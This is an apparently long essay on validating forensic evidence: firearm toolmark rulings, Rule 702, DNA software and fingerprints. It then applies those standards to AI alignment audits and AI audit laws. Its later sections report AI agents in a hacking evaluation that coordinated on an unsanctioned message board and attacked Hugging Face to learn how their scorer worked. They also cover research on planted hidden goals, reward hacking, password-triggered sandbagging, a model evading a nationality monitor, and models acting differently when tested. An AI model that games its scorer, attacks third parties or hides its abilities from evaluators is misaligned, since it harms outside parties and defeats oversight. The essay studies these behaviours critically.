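Fader worked through ten factors, the five from *Daubert* and five more that federal rule-makers had suggested in 2000. The dispute was mainly about error rates and standards.

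He accepted that examiners in studies seldom declare a false match, and called this by far the most persuasive evidence for the prosecution. He also accepted that the closed-set tests show that guns leave distinctive marks. But he doubted that the low error rates applied to casework, partly because examiners had called 65 percent of the different-gun bullet comparisons in the second Ames study inconclusive. If the inconclusive answers that leaned toward a match counted as matches, the false positive rate for bullets would rise from 0.7 to 10.13 percent.

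Results also depended heavily on the gun. When the bullets came from the same gun, examiners correctly declared a match 89.7 percent of the time for Berettas and 56.6 percent for Rugers. The record contained almost nothing on how a Taurus revolver would compare. A prosecution witness could say only that it was "mid-level" in quality.

The second Ames study also measured how consistently examiners classified the same bullets on AFTE's scale, which has three grades of inconclusive. Examiners who unknowingly repeated a comparison gave the same answer 79 percent of the time for bullets from the same gun and 65 percent of the time for bullets from different guns. When a second examiner did the comparison, the two examiners agreed 68 percent of the time for bullets from the same gun and 31 percent for bullets from different guns. McVeigh had testified before these results existed that "repeatability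 is not in question".

James Hamby, who had run the largest closed-set test, testified for the prosecution that in almost 50 years he had never known a second examiner to disagree with the first in real casework. He meant this as reassurance, though he also said that second examiners knew the first one's conclusion. Examiners in the second Ames study had often disagreed, so Fader took the agreement Hamby described as a strong sign that study results do not reliably represent casework.

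In assessing general acceptance, the court counted both firearm examiners and outside scientists as the relevant community. It would not rely only on people whose livelihood depends on the method, or ignore their experience, so it treated the factor as neutral. This seems the right way to fix the old weakness in the Frye test.

The court refused to consider any study that the trial judge had not seen, including Houston's blind tests, which the state cited on appeal. Appeal courts normally follow this rule, but it means that *Abruquah* rests on the evidence in one trial record. Parts of the ruling are already out of date. Fader counted it against the method that neither Ames study had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and reports on the second have since been published.

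### The dissents

Justice Hotten, joined by Justice Eaves, thought that the majority had taken over the work of the trial judge and the jury. As gatekeeper, a trial judge decides whether a method meets a minimum standard of reliability. This judge had held long hearings, considered every factor and explained his decision, so she thought the appeal judges should have upheld it even if they would have decided differently. She also thought the other evidence was so strong that any mistake was harmless.

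Justice Gould pointed out that PCAST invented the term "foundational validity" and that no rule of evidence requires a judge to adopt it. He also thought that the closed-set tests deserved more credit. Trained examiners almost always match all ten bullets to the right ten barrels, while someone guessing would do so once in 3,628,800 attempts.

He argued mainly that because McVeigh had declared a match, the court needed to know how often declared matches and eliminations are wrong, and that inconclusive answers do not bear on that. When inconclusive answers are excluded, the error rates in both Ames studies are below PCAST's 5 percent ceiling. He also argued that inconclusive answers are so much rarer in closed-set tests because of the design itself.

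Gould was less troubled than Fader by the disagreements between examiners. According to Stuckey's summary of Gould's calculations, merging the three grades of inconclusive raises agreement between two examiners to 72.4 percent for bullets from the same gun and 54.6 percent for bullets from different guns. Also, when examiners changed their answers, they mostly moved toward the correct answer.

That second figure is less reassuring than it looks. In the accuracy round, examiners eliminated the gun in 33.8 percent of different-gun bullet comparisons, called 65.3 percent inconclusive and declared a false match in 0.7 percent. If two examiners gave those answers at random, in those proportions, they would agree this often:

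0.338² + 0.653² + 0.007² = 0.54

So when two examiners compared bullets from different guns, they agreed on whether to eliminate hardly more often than chance would predict. For bullets from the same gun, chance would predict 63 percent agreement, and the observed figure was 72 percent. The proportions of each answer may have shifted a little between rounds, but probably not enough to matter. Yet an examiner who repeated a different-gun comparison gave the same answer almost 84 percent of the time, again with the three grades merged. The most likely explanation is that examiners and their laboratories follow different policies on when to eliminate a gun. This supports Fader's suspicion that an inconclusive answer depends on more than the marks, but it is little evidence that declared matches are often wrong.

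### What an examiner could have told the jury

Gould seems to have been right about which error rate matters, and his explanation of the closed-set tests is convincing. One defence expert had counted inconclusive answers as errors, which gave error rates of 53 percent for bullets and 44 percent for cartridge cases, and compared examiners to someone "flipping a coin". But the examiners declared a false match in fewer than one in a hundred different-gun comparisons, while someone flipping a coin would do so in about half.

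There is also a strong practical argument for letting jurors hear about a match. Judges routinely admit witnesses whose error rates nobody knows. Abruquah's jury, for example, heard from a jailhouse informant. Such informants have an obvious motive to lie, and no one had tested them on confessions known to be true or false. If judges exclude a tested method but admit the informant, the jury may end up with worse evidence.

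The reply is that jurors know to be wary of informants but tend to give considerable weight to experts with impressive credentials. A match also hurts a defendant more than most evidence does. Fader noted that the match in this case was the only direct evidence linking Abruquah's gun to the crime, and Gould agreed that any error in admitting it was not harmless.

A rough calculation shows how much the treatment of inconclusive answers affects the weight of a match. Examiners in the second Ames study declared a match for about 77 percent of bullets from the same gun and 0.7 percent of bullets from different guns. At those rates, a match multiplies the odds that the bullet came from this gun by about 110, which turns even odds into a probability of 99 percent. With the 10.13 percent false positive rate, a match multiplies the odds by at most about 10, even if examiners recognize every true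 match, and even odds become at most about 91 percent.

Under both calculations, a match is useful evidence but not proof. "Fired from the Taurus revolver" overstates that evidence, especially since no study in the record had established how well examiners do with that kind of gun. Jurors who hear only "consistent with" can't tell whether thousands of revolvers share the resemblance or examiners very rarely see it between different guns. The trial judge could have let McVeigh declare a match if he also told the jury how often examiners are wrong in tests, which guns the tests used, and how many answers were inconclusive. Fader left room for something like this when he wrote that experts with better data might be able to say how likely different guns are to leave such similar marks.

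Gould complained that the decision leaves trial judges "rudderless at sea", because it does not say what error rate would be good enough. The firearm examiners' association, AFTE, also objected that the court had given only vague guidance on what makes testimony "unqualified". That objection is fair, because it is unclear whether the court would accept an examiner's statement that his opinion is subjective as a sufficient qualification.

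Maryland's courts have since allowed the weaker wording. Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025) reports an appeal ruling that let an examiner testify that a single unknown gun could not be excluded as the source of the evidence from two crime scenes. The hair cases are a reason for caution about such testimony, because many juries that convicted innocent people had heard only that a hair could have come from the defendant.

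### Rule 702 before and after December 2023

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in federal courts. Its current version took effect on December 1, 2023. In paraphrase, the two versions compare as follows:

| | Before | Since December 1, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Burden | The rule did not say who had to persuade the judge, or to what standard | The side that offers the expert must show the judge that each condition below is more likely than not met |
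| Help | The expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury | Unchanged |
| Basis | The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data | Unchanged |
| Method | The testimony comes from reliable principles and methods | Unchanged |
| Application | The expert has reliably applied those principles and methods to the case | The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case |

The first change mainly corrected how judges applied the rule. Federal judges were already supposed to require this level of proof, but many had left the rule's conditions for the jury to decide. In 2022 Judge Patrick Schiltz, who chaired the committee that drafted the amendment, criticized them for this and for presuming that expert testimony is admissible.

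Under the amended rule, a judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's testimony is reliable, but need not decide whether the expert is right. A judge who reads the studies of a comparison method and thinks it equally likely that they do or do not show it to be reliable must therefore exclude the testimony. Many judges would once have admitted it and told the defence to cross-examine.

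The change in the last row is aimed at overstatement. Under the old wording, the judge considered whether the expert had applied the method properly. An examiner could apply it exactly as his profession taught and still claim more than the method can support. Under the new wording, the judge examines the opinion itself. Fader had reasoned similarly five months earlier under Maryland's own rule. He accepted that McVeigh had not departed from his field's methodology, but still found an analytical gap between the studies and the words "had been fired from".

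In its notes on the amendment, which Stuckey quotes, the committee wrote that forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty, or "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", if their method is subjective and so open to error. When they tell the jury how much weight a comparison deserves, they must draw only the inferences that a reliable use of the method supports. The committee also wrote that judges should consider the method's error rate, as estimated from studies of how often it gives accurate results.

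The advice about certainty requires little change from federal firearm examiners, because the Justice Department had already told them not to use such phrases. The limit on inferences could matter much more, because a judge who took it seriously might ask what evidence supports the department's approved opinion that the probability of a different source is negligible. But the committee did not say whether an examiner may still declare a match, so federal judges can continue to disagree.

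It is hard to tell whether the amendment has changed any rulings. Garrett and colleagues' count ends in 2022. The rule does not apply in state courts, so the Illinois judge who restored firearm evidence in 2024 was not bound by it. In September 2026 the judge in Charles McCrory's case called bite-mark identification speculation, but he was deciding whether an old trial had been fair, not whether to admit an expert under Rule 702. Measuring the amendment's effect would require counting all challenges before and after December 2023, including those judges rejected without a written opinion.

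### DNA software in the Third Circuit

In *United States v. Anderson* (2026), a federal appeals court applied the Daubert factors to a method with many validation studies. Police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identification. The state's crime laboratory could not say whether his DNA was in the mixture on the gun. The program TrueAllele then calculated that the DNA results were 11.5 trillion times more probable if Anderson had contributed than if some other white person had.

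The Third Circuit upheld the admission of the DNA software evidence. According to The National Law Review's *DNA Software Meets the Daubert Standard According to the Third Circuit* (2026), the judges relied on 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and on a false positive rate of 0.005 percent, compared with 2 to 6 percent for human analysts. Five unaffiliated programs had produced a similar ratio. The judges accepted that the software might have flaws but said Anderson could raise them in cross-examination.

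This is a much better use of cross-examination than in the older firearm cases, because the judges first found that the software had been tested and had a measured error rate. They also cited its admission by other courts and its use by defence lawyers, but these facts add little to the evidence from the studies.

The measured error rate is 1 in 20,000, while jurors hear a figure in the trillions. Nobody can check the jurors' figure directly, because that would take trillions of comparisons with people who did not contribute to the mixture. The figure depends on the program's model of DNA, so it still matters whether the tests covered mixtures like the one in this case.

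The judges also refused to let Anderson's side examine the source code, because they considered the independent testing sufficient. Tests can show that a program usually works, but they can miss a programming error that affects only unusual samples. A defence expert who could read the code might find one, and a court could order the expert to keep the code confidential. (A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's conditions to some machine-generated evidence offered without an expert.)

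### Fingerprints in New Jersey and guns in Colorado

A New Jersey court convicted French Lee of two burglaries at a pizza shop, and only a fingerprint comparison linked him to the crimes. His lawyers cited the National Research Council and PCAST, while the state cited more than 100 years of judicial acceptance. The trial judge admitted the comparison without a hearing.

On June 29, 2026, in *State v. Lee*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey unanimously ordered a review of fingerprint evidence. The lawyers Pease, Strauss and Goff, whose firm represented the Innocence Project in the case, call the decision one of the most significant judicial examinations of fingerprint evidence in decades. Under a 2023 ruling, New Jersey's courts keep old decisions based on the Frye test unless the science behind them has changed. The justices found the questions about fingerprints serious enough to investigate.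 They appointed a retired appeals judge, Carmen Messano, to decide whether the evidence meets the Daubert standard and what limits, if any, should apply to it.

The court did not find fingerprint evidence unreliable. Fingerprint comparison is one of the few methods PCAST approved, so Messano may well find it admissible. If so, the important question will be whether New Jersey's juries must hear the measured error rates, which range from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 24.

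In 2025 Colorado's Court of Appeals upheld two murder convictions involving firearm toolmark testimony. In one, an expert had concluded that a handgun from Ramon Rodriguez-Ortiz's truck fired two bullet fragments, though he could not conclusively link three cartridge cases to it, according to Colorado Lawyer's *People v. Rodriguez-Ortiz*. The judges found that researchers had "meaningfully tested" the method and that its error rate was low. They also relied on its acceptance by courts elsewhere.

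They distinguished *Abruquah* because the expert had told the jury that his conclusion was subjective and not based on any quantitative analysis, as Colorado Politics' *Colorado Supreme Court accepts cases about reliability of gun-to-bullet matching* reports. The expert in the second case, against Mauricio Alvarado-Vasquez, gave similar warnings. These warnings are honest and useful, and they meet part of the Maryland court's objection. Jurors learn from them how the examiner reached his opinion, but they also need to know how often such opinions are wrong.

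In February 2026 the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) agreed to hear both cases and reframed the question in the first as whether firearm toolmark analysis is admissible at all under the state's rules. In a brief supporting the defendants, the ACLU of Colorado (2026) argues that examiners should only describe class characteristics or say that a gun cannot be excluded, and that cross-examination does not fix the problem. The court's list of opinions through November 23, 2026, includes no decision in either case.

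## Testing audits of AI intentions without a known right answer

Judges in Maryland and Colorado could argue about firearm examiners' error rates because researchers had tested examiners on problems with known answers. For researchers who investigate AI models, one of the most important questions is what a model is trying to do, and it has no known answer. In an alignment audit, they investigate whether a model has goals or dispositions that its developer did not intend.

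Developers train a model on huge amounts of text and reward the answers they prefer, rather than writing its goals into it. Training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read like a list of instructions, so an auditor can't look up what the model intends. Researchers also disagree about whether there is one definite fact about what it intends.

### Why AI agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that can run programs and work through many steps without supervision. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken that way, so many agents had impossible tasks.

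OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates the risks of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning the workings of the scorer, the program that would mark the agents' work, rather than stealing answers.

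The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They asked another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could receive several labels:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
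| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two most common labels appear almost equally often, so these counts only weakly support the conclusion. Sol then chose a primary motive for each agent, picking the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of other attempts to learn about the scorer.

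If a quarter of the 60 agents in the first group really belonged in the second, each group would contain 45, and neither motive would lead. The investigators did not have time to inspect the labels carefully, so nobody knows whether Sol was wrong that often.

METR also reports that Sol made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5 percent of the attacking agents were copies of Sol, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators. The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves in six days, because most were extremely long.

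The agents' situation supports the conclusion better than the labels do. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. Many were also confident that their task was impossible. An agent in that position would gain little from a stolen answer but a lot from knowing how the scorer works.

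Some agents' reasoning doesn't fit either motive well. One leading coordinator wrote that it might find earlier agents' logs for its exact task, that even failed attempts could contain new ideas, and that it could "help broader ecosystem." A reader could reasonably classify this as a search for answers, curiosity or helpfulness. METR found that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them.

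### Checking a finding about motive

PCAST required a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate. Researchers could test findings about motive for the first two, checking repeatability by running Sol twice on the same transcripts and reproducibility by asking other people or models to label those transcripts independently.

An AI judge can do badly on even the first of these tests. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) had a judge rank ten candidates, then sent it exactly the same requests the next day. The researchers had decided in advance to require agreement of 0.99, but got 0.78. The candidates were almost tied, which made a stable ranking unusually difficult. Labels for motives might be much steadier, but someone has to measure their stability before relying on them.

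Consistent labels could still be wrong, because every reader of a transcript sees the same words and may misunderstand them in the same way. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the true motive, which the transcripts don't provide.

Investigators might get better evidence by giving the scorer's code to new copies of the model and seeing whether they still attacked. METR could not run this experiment on the internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

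Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that an investigator's access to a model determines what they can conclude after an incident. An investigator with the model's internal numbers and training data can look for causes there, while one with only logs can offer a partial reconstruction and a probable explanation. The METR investigators had unusually full logs, and "seemed primarily motivated" is about as strong a conclusion as such evidence allows.

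### Whether there is a fact to find

Every fired bullet came from a particular gun, even if the examiner never learns which one. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind question whether there is always a similar fact about whether a current AI model is being deceptive. They consider how to test a detector of strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. A test needs examples that researchers can confidently label deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that the field doesn't have enough such examples.

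It can be hard to tell whether misleading behavior is intentional. A stick insect fools predators with its shape and has no choice about it. A poker player who bluffs is acting on a belief about what the opponent will think. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, is harder to classify. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened.

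Some experiments on AI models resemble the case of the dog. In one, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this, or training might simply have given it a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely but would want further investigation. In other experiments, researchers ask a model to play a deceptive character, which makes it unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or following the instructions of a story.

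More experiments can help. If the dog keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, habit becomes the better explanation. Researchers can test a model more thoroughly because they can rerun a conversation with one detail changed. But to interpret the result, they need to know what the model believed about the changed situation, and its beliefs are hard to establish too. Smith and colleagues conclude that attributing beliefs and goals to current models is difficult at best and may be underdetermined, meaning that the evidence could fit several answers equally well.

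If so, disagreement between auditors would not prove that some of them were wrong, whereas it did when forensic dentists disagreed about whether an injury was a bite. Two auditors who assign different primary motives to the same agent might both be describing it fairly, in which case there would be no error rate to measure.

An auditor who reports a model's intentions as an expert finding claims a special skill, and it is reasonable to ask for evidence of that skill. Juries also judge intentions that nobody can look up, such as whether a defendant meant to kill, without having to provide such evidence. But jurors have spent their lives dealing with other people, and nobody presents their verdict as the result of a scientific method.

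At present, the strongest evidence of a model's intentions is often its chain of thought. Smith and colleagues accept this as a sound way to label current models, though possibly not future ones. The agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning, so they had less cause to disguise it. The investigators do not know why the agents assumed this.

### Planting a goal for auditors to find

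Researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and ask auditors to find it. They can then score the auditors' answers against that goal, roughly as they could score firearms examiners on bullets fired from a known gun.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used a model with the goal of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the way its answers are graded, and trained it to conceal that goal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three identified the goal.

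Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 19 to 99 percent. Adding teams would narrow that range but would only show how well people find this one goal in this one model. A team also can't repeat the test once it knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues dealt with both problems by building 56 models and using an AI agent as the auditor. They started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain situations: one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

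The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour, a method inspired by Marks and colleagues. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The gentler of two methods showed them answers that revealed nothing, and the stricter one also penalized confessions. Combining the fourteen behaviours with each way of planting them and each way of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

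The researchers then tested each model in 50 situations designed to bring out its hidden behaviour. Every model showed the behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. This check serves the same purpose as test-firing a pistol, since it confirms that the behaviour is present.

The auditor, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. Another AI model judged whether any of the ten described the planted behaviour. The auditor made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, including these:

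| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus summaries from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

An extra tool could make the audit worse because models adjusted for honesty often produced false reports of their own faults, which wasted the auditor's time.

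Other tools exposed behaviour that an auditor would hardly think to look for. One model praised Anthropic's researchers, but the auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When one tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

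The scoring is generous, because an auditor could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. A firearm examiner who named ten guns, one of them correct, would not get credit for an identification. But some guesses scored as wrong may have been right. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so they knew what they had added to each model but not everything else it might do.

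They also had better ground truth for behaviour than for intention. They describe one model as secretly wanting users to become attached to it. The 50 situations can show whether it steers conversations toward an emotional connection, but not whether it wants anything. Smith and colleagues likewise argue that the motives and beliefs of specially trained models are about as hard to determine as those of ordinary models.

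### False accusations

All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behavior to find, so its success rates measure only sensitivity. Measuring a false positive rate requires models with no hidden behavior, and the game that Marks and colleagues ran didn't include any either. Both tests resemble the closed-set bullet tests in which the right gun was always present.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such models. A model sandbags when it conceals its abilities during a test, which matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. One team, mostly from Britain's AI Security Institute, prepared five models, two of which performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a secret password. The password supplied the ground truth, because a model counted as a sandbagger only if it scored at least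 ten percentage points higher on some task with the password.

The other three models were innocent, though the team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A second team then had 160 hours of work to decide which models were sandbagging. It classified one of the five correctly, catching one sandbagger but missing the other and accusing all three innocent models.

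The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models. Training on a single worked example restored a sandbagger's full performance, which makes the method useful for removing sandbagging. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been. This time the auditors classified two of the five models correctly.

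After three false accusations in three chances, the true rate of false accusations could still be as low as 37 percent by the logic of PCAST's confidence bound, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. Taylor and colleagues do not estimate a rate, because they had one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game. The innocent models were also built to look suspicious, and few real models would be.

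Without an audit's false positive rate, nobody can tell how likely a flagged model is to have a hidden goal. Suppose that one model in 100 has a hidden goal and that an audit detects such goals 58 percent of the time, a figure borrowed from the best overall rate in AuditBench. If the audit also flagged 5 percent of models without hidden goals, a flagged model would have about a 10 percent chance of having one. If it flagged half of them, the chance would be about 1 percent, hardly more than before the audit.

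### Do planted goals resemble real ones?

PCAST wanted test samples to represent the evidence in real cases. Developers mainly worry about goals that arise during training without anyone planting them, and it is unclear whether these are easier or harder to find than planted ones.

Planted goals may be easier to detect. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal activity, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a goal that developed more diffusely might leave a fainter trace. But planted goals could also be harder to detect, because the sandbagging models had learned directly to underperform and had no need to reason about it where an auditor might read the reasoning. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that worked out its own strategy might reveal it, or might resist the auditors more cleverly. The success rate measured on planted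 goals could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in real audits.

AuditBench's own results give the best reason for caution, because its success rates depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the models easiest to audit and 22.2 percent on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in training method. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. There is therefore little basis for applying these success rates to goals that nobody planted.

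The auditor may be unrepresentative too. It was a single AI model working within a fixed limit, whereas a developer preparing to release an important model could use people, stronger models and far more time. The researchers also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in the results, which may make the refined tools look slightly better than they are.

Firearm researchers can use guns that the police have seized, but nobody has a comparable collection of models with confirmed unintended goals. Building one would require trusting the findings of audits, and the test is supposed to justify that trust. The collection could include the Hugging Face agents, but they would be labeled according to METR's judgment of their motive, which is no more reliable for scoring audits than the criminal convictions used to score some bite-mark tests.

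Planted objectives are still useful. They let researchers compare tools on the same problems, and they can expose a bad method with little effort. An auditor who can't find a deliberately planted goal shouldn't claim much confidence about finding subtler ones. Success is weaker evidence than failure, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways.

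### When the model knows about the test

Some examiners in Houston recognized mock cases and may have answered them more cautiously. Audits of AI models have a further problem. The marks on a cartridge case stay the same whoever looks at them, but a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test than it does in ordinary use. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading models did this during evaluations.

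The Hugging Face agents knew that OpenAI was testing them from their instructions, which described the task and included a claim that the agents would fail if they used any other weakness. They also read the published ExploitGym paper and planned around a transcript check that OpenAI had never set up. Of the 100 agents in METR's sample, 97 appeared to act partly out of an interest in the scorer, as test-takers would.

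That makes it hard to predict what they would do in ordinary work, where there may be no scorer to fool. They might have no reason to attack anyone, or they might try to get a customer's approval by any means. The METR investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, or what the agents would have done in other circumstances.

To measure how a model's behavior changes when it believes it is being tested, researchers could give it the same task many times, sometimes presented as a test and sometimes as real work. They can start each run from an identical copy of the model, which is impossible with a human examiner. Making the task look like real work is difficult. If the model recognizes it as a test, both versions are tests, and finding no difference would be falsely reassuring. A result for one model may also not hold for its successor.

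### Predicting behaviour without settling intention

Auditors can often avoid the question of intention. Smith and colleagues give the example of chatbots that flatter people and may reinforce their delusions. It is hard to tell whether such a chatbot means to mislead anyone, but developers can count how often it agrees with false statements, change its training and count again.

The loan model allows a similar test. Researchers could submit each application twice, changing only the nationality, and compare the summaries. If the wording is consistently harsher for one nationality, the model discriminates, whatever the reason. Auditors could also predict how often the wording will be harsher, and others could score the prediction. It would then be clear what counts as an error, and auditors could build a track record, much as firearm examiners can.

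An audit can meet PCAST's standard with claims about how often a model does something under stated conditions, whether changing one condition changes the result, or which of two models does it more often. If a model never misbehaves in 3,000 independent trials, the upper bound on its rate of misbehavior is about 1 in 1,000 by PCAST's formula.

That bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. A model that behaved well because it recognized the test would pass all 3,000 and could still misbehave afterwards. Smith and colleagues concentrate on strategic deception because a model capable of it might defeat the behavioural measurements that work well for flattery. An auditor who declares that a model has no hidden goals is making a claim about untested situations, which counts of behaviour in tests cannot establish.

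Behavioural tests also can't fully settle why something happened in the past, but they can make a claim about motive easier to check. If the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, agents that already have the scorer's code should attack less often, while agents that have only a list of correct flags should attack about as often as before. Opposite results would count against METR's explanation, even if nobody could say exactly what a motive is. The main model isn't publicly available, but GPT-5.6 Sol is, and researchers could run this experiment on it in a sealed environment.

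## When AI audit findings carry legal or policy weight

Nobody has measured how often alignment audits wrongly flag or clear ordinary models, but AI audits already have consequences. In 2026, Illinois ordered the largest AI developers to hire independent auditors, California passed two laws about who may do such audits, and OpenAI shelved a model after its own tests.

### What the rules ask of auditors

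Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), California and New York already had safety and reporting laws for large developers, but Illinois went further by requiring an annual independent audit.

The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own plan. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each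 later one.

Much of this is ordinary compliance work. An auditor can tell from documents whether a developer published its plan on time, and nobody needs a black-box study for that. But if a plan promises, for example, that the developer will not release a model that hides its abilities, checking that promise requires the kind of finding that nobody has validated.

The law also requires a developer to tell the state within 72 hours if it reasonably believes that a model has used "deceptive techniques" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone can confidently label current models deceptive, so developers will probably disagree about which incidents they have to report.

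California enacted its two laws on September 9, 2026, though most of their duties start later. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may audit compliance with state AI law. They must tell the state the basis for any claims about the "accuracy, reliability, or validity" of their methods, and every audit report must describe the audit's limitations. These requirements come closest to PCAST's demand for evidence. But an auditor who makes no such claims apparently does not have to explain anything, and one who does may redact trade secrets from the explanation.

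The other law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must submit their proposed metrics and methods, but not evidence of how often those methods are wrong. Developers don't have to hire these organizations. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

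The federal arrangements are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Nobody can enforce it in court. Earlier that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

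| Rule or pledge | Independence | Credentials | Measured error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the result | "Demonstrated competence", including experience with technical safety experts | Not required |
| AB 1405 | No conflicting interests, no auditing one's own work, and a 12-month gap for former employees who worked on the subject of the audit | Registration, and a team with the necessary skills | Not required, but auditors must give the basis for any accuracy claims |
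| SB 813 | The state must consider it before designating an organization | Designation by the state, based partly on technical expertise | Not required |
| White House accord | External auditor | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges | Outside evaluators inside the company | None reported | None reported |

The rules cover who the auditors are and who pays them. These are sensible things to check, but institutional safeguards don't guarantee correct findings. The crime laboratory in Rhode Island was accredited and had standard procedures when its examiners matched 13 cartridge cases to the wrong pistol.

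Evaluators embedded at an AI developer could improve the evidence. METR's investigators could not rerun the main model from the Hugging Face attack, but someone already inside OpenAI might have asked the company to preserve it. Embedded evaluators would also depend on the developer for access and work alongside its staff every day. The National Research Council wanted crime laboratories out of police departments partly because of similar ties.

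### Evidence produced by a machine

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already applies when a human auditor testifies as an expert in federal court. Proposed Rule 707 would extend Rule 702's reliability conditions to some machine output that a party offers without an expert. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) describes the target as AI output "tantamount to an expert opinion".

Suppose a lawyer wanted to prove why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If the lawyer submitted GPT-5.6 Sol's labels of the agents' motives on their own, Rule 707 would presumably require evidence that Sol labels motives reliably. If a METR investigator testified and relied on the labels, Rule 702 would cover the testimony. Neither rule would bind a company deciding whether to release a model, or a state official deciding whether to investigate one, since rules of evidence govern courts. (This reading is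 an inference from the proposal's scope. No court has had to apply the rule.)

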